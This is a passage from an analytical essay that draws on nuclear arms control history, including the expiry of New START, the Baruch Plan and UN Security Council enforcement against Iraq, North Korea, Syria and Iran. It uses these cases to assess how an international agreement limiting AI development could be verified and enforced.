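New START had already used its one permitted extension and was due to expire on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year, though without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently never answered it. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a new and better one instead. Six days later Russia said it would observe the old limits for as long as the United States did, according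 to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*.

Nothing firm has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If the deal existed, it did not produce a lasting arrangement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, later described the United States and Russia as having no arms control treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new treaty. Some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war survive, but they do not limit arsenals.

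The United States wants any new deal to include China. China, with a little over 600 warheads, says the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 each, should make deep cuts first. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised further dialogue but announced no concrete agreement, Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

### What held the treaties up, and whether AI has it

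Nuclear deterrence, which existed independently of the treaties, was their most important support. Each country had enough warheads on submarines and in silos to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. A few hundred extra missiles would not have changed that, so cheating offered little and weak enforcement was enough to deter it. In the repeated game described earlier, suppose cheating is worth 3.2, complying 3 and a collapsed agreement 1. The agreement then holds if a government's weight on the future is at least (3.2 − 3)/(3.2 − 1), or about 0.09.

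The same formula shows how such a treaty can collapse. If a government comes to think it would be almost as well off without the agreement, say with a payoff of 2.9, the threshold rises to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Cheating is no more tempting than before, but the government now has little to lose from the other side's retaliation. This roughly fits Russia's position on the INF Treaty once its neighbours had missiles that the treaty barred it from building.

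For now, the threat of nuclear retaliation also supports AI arms control agreements, at least between the United States and China. That support would disappear if AI gave one of them a decisive advantage, and the argument for an enforcer is about that case.

Both treaties also benefited from slow changes in weapons technology. The INF Treaty allowed three years for destroying the missiles, and New START allowed seven for its reductions. Five years passed between the public accusation over the 9M729 and the American withdrawal, and the delay did not put either country at the other's mercy. AI changes much faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026) cites an estimate by the American AI company Anthropic that others would match Mythos, its model for finding and exploiting software flaws, within six to 18 months. If an AI agreement took five years to respond to a violation,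 the systems involved would be several generations out of date by then.

The inspectors also had objects to count. A missile is large and comes from a known factory, and it cannot be duplicated like an AI model, which anyone who has the files can copy. Chips and data centres are easier to count than models, but a count does not show what they are being used for. Votkinsk is the closest parallel, because legal and illegal products there looked alike and inspectors could tell them apart only through constant checks at the gate. Most large data centres would present the same problem, and a banned training run might differ from a permitted one only in its software. The 9M729 is also a warning, because the verification system worked well for known types of missile but poorly for a hidden property of a new one.

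Timing matters as well as technology. Ferguson points out that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States. He thinks China, by contrast, needs an AI agreement now because being behind makes it vulnerable to American pre-emption. He may be right, but China is also behind in nuclear weapons, and there it refuses limits that would lock in its inferiority. A deal on AI would probably have to offer the weaker side more than a freeze.

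### Did the treaties succeed?

On a favourable reading, two enemies kept important limits for decades without an enforcer. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years and New START 15. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of bilateral agreements with the steep fall in both countries' stockpiles since the Cold War. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that both countries had grown used to having their deployments "laid bare to the other side". Even after inspections stopped, Russia apparently valued American restraint enough not to build far beyond the limits.

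A sceptic would reply that the treaties recorded what both governments already wanted. The largest cuts came when relations were at their best, and cooperation broke down when relations worsened. Russia suspended New START over American support for Ukraine, which had nothing to do with missile numbers. The INF Treaty let either party leave on six months' notice if that party itself decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

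The treaties achieved more while they were in force than the sceptic allows, though the sceptic is right about how they ended. Inspectors could tell American planners how many warheads a particular Russian missile carried, which the planners could not have learned through goodwill alone. Without such knowledge, each side has reason to plan for the worst and build more than it needs.

An enforcer probably would not have saved either treaty. Neutral inspectors might have settled the facts about Russia's 9M729 missile if Russia had let them examine it properly, but making Russia scrap it would have meant coercing a state with thousands of nuclear warheads. No outside body could have made the United States value a two-party limit while China's arsenal was growing, although the United States might have valued a wider agreement that included China.

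Each country could accept that these deals might end because it could still defend itself afterward. An AI agreement with the INF Treaty's six-month exit clause would be much more dangerous if one side could gain a decisive advantage soon after leaving. The other would then have six months to catch up, negotiate or attack.

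## The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed handing the dangerous parts of the technology to an international authority. The proposal is the closest precedent for putting AI under a common enforcer, because it dealt with one new technology and came before the arms race was fully under way.

The United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy in November 1945. A month later Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had twelve members. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department appointed five consultants to prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants worked for more than seven weeks.

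### Why inspection alone would fail

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues unanimously rejected the obvious plan of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check. They started from the fact that atomic power and atomic bombs require much of the same work: mining uranium, refining it, and then either enriching it or making plutonium from it in a reactor. If governments may do all this for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to work out what a plant's owner intends to do with the product.

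The consultants doubted that inspectors could reliably detect cheating. A single large enrichment plant would need about 300 of them, and they would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Few able people would want a career spent looking for evidence of bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the science and would not know to look for new types of factory. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

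The Baruch Plan proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be a violation whatever they meant to do with the ore, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

This could work because uranium was the only natural material able to sustain a chain reaction. National governments and firms could keep the safer activities, such as medical tracers, small research reactors and power stations that ran on "denatured" fuel. The consultants thought this fuel would be very hard to turn into bombs, and they expected about half of all atomic power to come from such stations. But denaturing does not work, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*,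 which draws lessons for AI from this case. Much of what the consultants called safe would therefore have needed closer control than they planned.

Barnard and colleagues relied more on early warning than on punishment. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would see it and could respond, if necessary by seizing the plants on theirs. In effect, the penalty for cheating was an arms race from a roughly equal start. This made the plan closer to a self-enforcing agreement with very good early warning than to enforcement by a sovereign, as Hobbes proposed.

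### What Baruch added

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he made several changes to the plan, including leaving more of the mining and refining to private industry and adding penalties.

In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, which the Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan*, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Governments would agree in advance on penalties for five offences:

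- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material fit for a bomb
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed
- interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence

Under the Baruch Plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch's main reason was that there would be little time to debate a response. Once the Atomic Development Authority had plants in several countries, he said, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. A body enforcing an AI arms control agreement would have just as little time.

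Baruch did not explain who would carry out the punishment. His proposed Authority would have had scientists, inspectors and plant managers but no soldiers, so punishing a great power would probably have meant the other great powers going to war with it. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, therefore thought the veto hardly mattered. Wallace argued that if a state broke the treaty, the other parties would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic".

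Zaidi and Dafoe side with these critics and call the veto strategically irrelevant. That goes a little too far, because a ruling that nobody could block might have made hesitant governments act sooner. But Baruch's clause would only have removed a legal obstacle to enforcement, without supplying any force.

### The Soviet reply and the order of steps

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan to ban the bomb first. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, governments would destroy their existing bombs within three months and, within six, pass laws setting severe penalties for violations. Two UN committees would organise the exchange of scientific information and watch over the agreement. Both would be under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

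| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs dangerous plants** | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| **Response to a violation** | Early warning, then action by other states | Agreed penalties, with no veto | Penalties under national law, with the veto kept |
| **When the United States gives up its bombs** | At a stage to be negotiated | Once controls are working | Within three months |

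Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Under both American plans, the Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and taking control of it. The Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners its deposits while the United States still had bombs and was perhaps making more. In his covering letter to the 1946 report, Acheson noted that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop production when the Authority opened. Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

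The Soviet sequence was no better for the Americans, who would have had to destroy all their atomic weapons within three months and then trust other governments to prosecute their own bomb-makers.

Dividing the process into stages did not solve this. Suppose the United States values a working system of control at 8 and its monopoly at 6, so it sincerely prefers control. It then surveys Soviet mines and factories and learns how far behind the Soviet Union is and where to bomb. The monopoly is now worth 9, so the United States does better by stopping there and keeping its monopoly. A Soviet government that foresees this will keep the surveyors out, even if it believes the original offer was honest. The order of stages the Soviet Union proposed would give it a similar incentive to break the agreement, because a secret Soviet programme would be worth far more once the American bombs were gone.

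Stages help only if completing one does not make either side more inclined to quit. Such a stage is hard to find when one side has all the bombs and the other has only its secrets.

Barnard and colleagues had left the order of steps to later negotiation. They thought it might decide whether governments accepted the controls, but not whether the controls would work. They also assured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position because it would still have the plants. That advantage gave Soviet readers a good reason to refuse the plan.

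The Soviet position moved a little in the six months after Baruch's speech, although Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* claims that neither side "budged an inch". In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov. In October a Soviet physicist, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, warned that his government seemed to oppose all verification. In November Molotov proposed permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. This would have let inspectors in while preserving the Soviet Union's power to block any action that followed.

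At the end of December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it with the same veto that Baruch wanted to set aside. Talks continued without result, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The LessWrong post *You need to know about the Baruch plan* treats that test as the moment when the chance of a central atomic authority was lost. The Commission closed in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

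### Why it failed

One explanation is that Stalin was always going to build a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The programme alone doesn't prove this, since the United States also kept building bombs while it negotiated, and Stalin might have wanted something to trade. Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up the American bombs, which would make Stalin's refusal partly a response to the one he expected from Washington. Still, Holloway's article for the Wilson Center suggests that Stalin wanted a coherent alternative to the American plan so that the United States would not gain politically from its monopoly, and it gives no sign that he was looking for a deal.

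The Soviet Union had specific reasons to fear inspection. Inspectors could have revealed targets for American bombers, and American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviets from getting the bomb. By the time the Soviet Union accepted American inspectors under the INF Treaty, it had an arsenal that could survive an attack, so inspection was much less dangerous. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's interest, which is true but too general to explain much.

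The Soviet government also had reason to fear the Authority itself. Skobeltsyn expected any international body to be American in practice. The December vote supports him, because the Soviet Union would have lost by a wide margin in a commission without vetoes. A state that is always in the minority can see a supranational body as much like an alliance of its rivals.

The American side was reluctant too. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department, explains that Washington saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe and, with its own army shrinking fast, would not give up the bomb without adequate controls. Many officials also thought the monopoly would last for years, which gave them little reason to trade it for a treaty. As late as 1948, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and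 technical skill to come close to matching it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a year later.

Some historians go further and suspect that Baruch designed his terms to be refused. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one who calls the plan an obvious propaganda ploy. They also list motives such as vanity and a wish to protect the United States if the Soviet Union broke its word. By the middle of 1946, they find, the American administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government was doing the same, and historians doubt that it ever expected the Americans to accept Gromyko's plan. The evidence that both sides were cynical during the talks is stronger than the evidence that Baruch meant his terms to be refused. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, at least, seems to have been written in the belief that its plan could work.

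Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They can imagine success only if history had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equal in military power. This seems right. Stalin's determination was probably enough to make the plan fail, but the order of steps is more worrying for AI, because it could prevent an agreement even between two governments that both wanted one.

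### The lessons AI writers draw

Writers on AI have drawn opposite conclusions from the Baruch Plan. Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, describes 1946 as a critical juncture that humanity missed. He hopes that a breakthrough in fusion power will create another such juncture, and that states will use the opportunity to agree on a peace treaty that also restrains military superintelligence. But the atomic bomb had just destroyed two cities in 1945, and even that did not produce an agreement.

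*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, an Oxford paper, turns to an international monopoly on advanced AI after finding no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the contrary lesson that a single monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The later history of nuclear inspection supports his view on feasibility, but it doesn't show that partial measures would be enough for AI, since partial nuclear measures did not stop the superpowers from building thousands of warheads.

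The comparison with AI also fails in several respects. Governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. An authority in 1946 could have taken over a few government plants, but an AI authority would have to control commercial data centres that serve millions of customers. The Acheson–Lilienthal distinction between safe and dangerous plants is hard to apply to AI because the same data centre can do both safe and dangerous work.

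Software is also easy to copy. Everyone would notice if a government sent people to occupy a reactor, but a government could steal an AI model by copying its files, and that might raise no alarm. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip. According to CyberScoop, data and algorithms are essentially impossible to control, but only a handful of companies make the processors that leading models need. This is why plans for joint ownership tend to focus on compute. A ban on unlicensed chip factories would be something like the 1946 plan's ban on unlicensed mines, though millions of chips are already in private hands.

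Another difference might make an AI agreement easier to reach. In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, so it and the Soviet Union could not take an equal first step. The United States and China are much closer in AI. They could both stop training larger models on the same day, and neither would have to disarm first, although the one that was behind would be agreeing to stay there. Each would also need to know that the other had stopped.

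But near-equality may not last, and a small lead could matter more in AI than it did with bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. If so, the state ahead at each stage of an AI agreement will have a reason to delay the next one.

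## The UN Security Council as enforcer in Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran

Governments never built the international atomic authority proposed in 1946, so dealing with states that acquire forbidden weapons fell to the UN Security Council. No other body can legally order nearly every state to act and authorise force against one that refuses, so the Council's record is the closest thing to a test of a common enforcer.

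### The Council's powers on paper

Under Article 25 of the 1945 United Nations Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council decides what counts as a threat to the peace, so it does not have to wait for an attack or a broken treaty. It can tell members to cut off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations with a state. If it considers those measures inadequate, Article 42 lets it use air, sea or land forces. The Charter normally keeps the UN out of a country's domestic affairs, but that protection does not apply to enforcement. In law, the Council could treat an AI training run in a private data centre as a threat to the peace.

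A Security Council decision to impose sanctions or authorize force needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member (the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France). A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes recommending a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

The UN Charter was meant to give the Security Council armed forces without its having to find them in each crisis. Under Article 43, all members undertake to make forces available to the Council "on its call", under agreements to be negotiated "as soon as possible". Article 45 adds national air units that members would hold ready for urgent joint action. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement.

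### Why the UN has no army

In February 1946 the Council asked its Military Staff Committee, made up of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff, to work out what forces the Council needed. *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* (Geib, 1974) traces how the talks broke down. The main disagreements were between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
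|---|---|---|
| **Troops** | About 300,000 | About 125,000 |
| **Aircraft** | 1,250 bombers and 2,250 fighters | 600 bombers and 300 fighters |
| **Each power's share** | Whatever it could best supply | Equal shares on land, at sea and in the air |
| **Where the forces would wait** | Anywhere they had a legal right to be | In their own countries |
| **When they would leave after an operation** | "As soon as possible" | Within 30 to 90 days |

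The dispute over each country's share of the force mattered most. China and France could not contribute much, so equal shares would have kept the whole force small. Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, argued that unequal shares would let the strongest states use the force for their own ends. The Soviet fear was understandable because, as Geib points out, the United States could count on a friendly majority at the UN. But Britain, France and China also wanted a smaller force than the Americans did. The talks failed in August 1948.

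None of the five powers would accept a force outside the veto's control. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state during most of the war, had told leading senators that the United States wanted the veto for its own benefit. If the effort had succeeded in 1948, the Council would therefore have had an army to use against weaker states, but no way to coerce the five states that had built it.

The Council has no forces of its own, so it authorizes military action and depends on governments to volunteer troops. It did this in Korea in 1950, while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings, and after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Governments that contribute usually have their own reasons to fight.

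### Iraq, 1991–98

The Council's best result came in Iraq, in circumstances that nobody could count on for an AI agreement. An American-led coalition had just driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. As a condition of the ceasefire in April 1991, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any work on a nuclear bomb. Sanctions would continue until it did. A new UN Special Commission and a team from the IAEA gained the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq.

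Before the war, IAEA inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site without noticing a secret programme to enrich uranium, largely because they looked only at what Iraq had declared. With their new powers and tips from foreign intelligence services, they uncovered it within months. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September Iraqi forces trapped another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about the bomb programme. Iraq did not admit its full germ weapons programme until 1995, after inspectors had traced its purchases of growth medium for bacteria and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law had defected.

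Military force backed up the inspectors in Iraq. When Iraq barred their aircraft in January 1993, American, British and French planes bombed Iraqi targets, and the inspectors' flights resumed. Over seven years, the UN Special Commission supervised the destruction of about 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty.

The great powers' agreement did not last. By 1998 Russia, China and France wanted to ease the sanctions, which were causing ordinary Iraqis great hardship, and Iraq had stopped cooperating with the inspectors. They left in December, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. The bombing did not get the inspectors back in, and they stayed away for almost four years. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi leadership. The reports gave other governments a reason to be wary of any inspectorate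 that relied on American help.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles when the United States invaded four months later. American investigators afterwards concluded that Iraq had got rid of nearly all its banned weapons in 1991. The Council had disarmed Iraq, but the United States, its leading enforcer, did not believe that Iraq had disarmed. The same disbelief could weaken an AI agreement, because a government that expects punishment whether or not it complies has little reason to comply.

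### North Korea

IAEA inspectors quickly found signs that North Korea had misreported its plutonium production, but governments were slow to act. The country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it let in the inspectors in May 1992. It told them it had separated plutonium only once. Within months, laboratory analysis of samples from its plants indicated that it had done so several times and might be hiding some of the plutonium. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea kept waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty.

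The agency took the case to the Security Council, which in May asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. China opposed sanctions. The United States considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and a war might have killed enormous numbers of people. The United States negotiated instead, and under a 1994 agreement North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

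The freeze held for eight years under IAEA monitoring. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment as well. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, 14 years after the first discrepancies.

Russia and China voted for those sanctions and for several tougher rounds up to 2017. But in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on evasion, ending 14 years of monitoring. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Britain's ambassador has since accused Russia of receiving North Korean missiles for its war in Ukraine. If she is right, Russia's veto ended an investigation into its own purchases.

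The IAEA can still detect some of North Korea's nuclear activity. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board on 18 November 2026 that North Korea had been enlarging its enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September and had finished the exterior by late October, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*. He called the programme a clear violation of the Council's resolutions. Detection took weeks, and there is no sign that the Council will act.

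### Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. UN inspectors were already in the city to investigate earlier reports of chemical attacks, and within four weeks they confirmed the use of sarin. Their mandate did not let them name the attacker. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened to bomb it. Russia, Syria's ally, then helped arrange an alternative, under which Syria would join the treaty banning chemical weapons and hand over its stocks. The Council made the plan binding in late September. By the following summer, about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country.

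Syria had not declared everything, however, and chemical attacks continued. In 2015 the Council created a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, to identify those responsible. The team blamed the government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on its findings.

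Two months later, sarin killed scores of people in Khan Shaykhun. Within three days, before investigators had reached a finding, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. The investigators took almost seven months to conclude that the government was responsible. Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate two days before they reported and blocked two more attempts in November, so the team had to close. Another attack in April 2018 led to American, British and French strikes. None of this forced Syria to give up its remaining chemical weapons.

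The OPCW's members partly bypassed the vetoes in June 2018. No state has a veto in their conference, which voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame itself. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian government for more attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The 2018 vote restored a way to identify those responsible for attacks, but the OPCW still had no means to stop them. The Syrian government fell in December 2024, when rebels overran Damascus.

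### Iran

An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. IAEA inspectors confirmed its purpose the next year, and the Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. In 2015, Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear program in a deal with the five permanent members and Germany, in return for sanctions relief. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that a bomb requires.

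The negotiators also found a way round the veto, known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return automatically. Because vetoing that resolution would bring the sanctions back, no permanent member could use its veto to prevent their return.

The United States, a permanent member of the Security Council, was the first party to abandon the Iran nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. No UN body could make the United States return or penalize it for leaving. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later and reached 60% uranium enrichment in 2021.

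In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites without the Council's approval. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that inspectors last located 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% there, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, but they do not know where it is now.

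Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned on 27 September. Russia and China called the move illegal and refused to help carry it out. By September 2026, the committee meant to oversee the sanctions had not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. It had no chair, and The National reports that Russia and China had rejected all eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel.

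On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Council, for the first time in twenty years. Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the expert panel monitoring sanctions, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it. The sanctions still apply, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), but the Council has lost its own means of finding out who is breaking them.

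The United States and Israel began a new war on 28 February 2026, and talks in early November failed to end it. Iran's deputy foreign minister said that month that inspectors could not return until the war was permanently over and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that they would help the United States assess the damage from its bombing. The Soviet Union had a similar fear of inspectors in 1946. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told its board that the attacks had caused the loss of monitoring and that the agency was blaming the victim, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. Arab News reports that at the Security Council in September, an American envoy dismissed Iran's further claim that security concerns prevent inspections. She pointed out that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine, which she called a worse war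 zone.

Iran has a legal duty to account for its uranium, and the four Western governments on the IAEA board say there is no technical obstacle to access. But while the bombing reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium, it also made inspectors lose track of a stockpile they had been able to measure. Nobody outside Iran now knows where it is or how much is left. In June 2026 Grossi told the board that the conflict had damaged the nuclear inspection system (IAEA, 2026). Similarly, an attack on a data centre might destroy the chips while copies of the model survived elsewhere.

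Iran also faces a commitment problem. Geo News' *What's included in talks to end the Iran war and reopen Hormuz?* (2026) reports that Iranian officials want an external guarantee of any new agreement, because both attacks on Iran came during negotiations. The Council cannot give them a guarantee that would bind the United States.

### What decided whether anyone acted

Inspectors found important evidence in all four cases, often with help from foreign intelligence, defectors and opposition groups. The time the Council took to issue a binding order after the first solid evidence varied far more than the quality of the evidence.

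| Case | From evidence to a binding Council order | Who used force | What the violator kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Iraq** | None, since the ceasefire terms already bound it | The United States and Britain, with France in 1993 | Almost nothing |
| **North Korea** | 14 years | Nobody | Its nuclear weapons |
| **Syria** | Five weeks in 2013, and no new penalty in 2017 | The United States, with Britain and France in 2018 | Undeclared chemical weapons |
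| **Iran** | About four years | Israel and the United States | Enriched uranium that inspectors cannot find |

Syria gives the clearest comparison because the country, the type of weapon and the Council were the same in 2013 and 2017. In 2013 the inspectors could not say who had used sarin, but the Council acted within weeks because the United States and Russia had made a deal. In 2017 the investigators named the culprit, but the Council did nothing because Russia objected. Better verification would not have changed that result. The probability of detection (*p*) was often high, but the probability of action (*q*) depended on whether the violator had a protector.

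Governments that used force relied on their own militaries, and after 1991 they usually acted without clear authority from the Council. Such force can still deter violations, but it isn't applied consistently. Iran kept to its nuclear limits for three years and was heavily bombed after it stopped, while North Korea built nuclear weapons and has not been attacked. Other governments could reasonably conclude that they are most at risk before a weapon is ready, and that they should finish it quickly. Nuclear weapons do not explain the whole difference, because North Korea's artillery protected it before it had a bomb. But a state that believed AI could give it a decisive advantage would have the same reason to hurry, and would try to finish before anyone could organise a response.

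Sanctions and inspections sometimes achieved a good deal. Iraq disarmed, most of Syria's declared chemicals left the country, and North Korea's plutonium plants stood idle for eight years. But all three were weak states facing much stronger ones, and a threat of war contributed to each result.

### When the violator has a veto

The Security Council met to discuss AI in September 2026, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members, and either could veto any measure to enforce limits on itself. The veto is hard to remove because changing the UN Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members. A permanent member can also block its own expulsion from the UN, since expulsion requires the Council's recommendation.

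Permanent members have used this protection repeatedly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States vetoed resolutions calling on it to comply. On 25 February 2022, the day after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw. The UN General Assembly, which can only recommend action, then made the same demand with 141 votes in favour, but Russia continued the war.

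If the United States and China agreed to limits on themselves, they could still use the Council to impose the same limits on other states, much as all five permanent members used it against North Korea after 2006. That would help stop a third country from overtaking them, but each would still be relying on the other's promise to comply.

Supporters of a stronger body would answer that the veto caused these failures, and that an AI authority could work without one. The OPCW's 2018 vote partly supports this, since its members restored an investigation that Russia had shut down. A majority could raise *q* by declaring a great power in breach, obliging the other members to stop trading with it and making it harder for them to claim that the facts were unclear.

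Snapback is a less encouraging precedent. It removed the veto where it would normally protect a violator, and it worked legally. Russia and China then refused to recognise the result, and the process for enforcing it stopped. If two great powers can block enforcement on behalf of Iran, either could do so with more determination to protect itself. A rule against vetoes changes what a body may legally decide, but its members still have to carry out the decision.

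The hardest objection is that an authority trying to disarm an established nuclear power by force would be starting a war with a state that could destroy its members' cities. Nobody has ever tried this. In all four cases, the governments that used force or seriously considered it faced a state without a tested nuclear weapon. Giving the authority its own troops would not help much. They might deploy more readily than a national army, but they would still need bases, and the countries hosting them would become targets.

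This doesn't make enforcement impossible in principle. Suppose that governments put the harm from a violation at *V* and the harm from nuclear war at *L*. An attack on the violator's data centres has a chance *s* of stopping the project and a chance *r* of leading to nuclear war. Leaving aside its other costs, the attack is worth making only if

*sV* > *rL*

If nuclear war would be a hundred times as bad as the violation and an attack would work half the time, attacking is worthwhile only if the risk of war is below 0.5%. If the governments thought the violation was half as bad as nuclear war, they would accept any risk below 25%. During the Cold War, NATO threatened to risk nuclear war over West Berlin, and the threat seems to have been believable enough. An authority's threat could also be believable if its members thought a rival's superintelligence would endanger their survival.

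But they would have to agree on that before the system existed, probably on disputed evidence. Governments that thought the danger was remote would refuse to take part, and others would want someone else to bear the risk. The violator would also be harder to persuade than the Soviet Union was over Berlin, because NATO was asking Moscow to leave things as they were. An AI authority would be asking a government to stop something it had already started, perhaps shortly before it expected to gain a decisive advantage.

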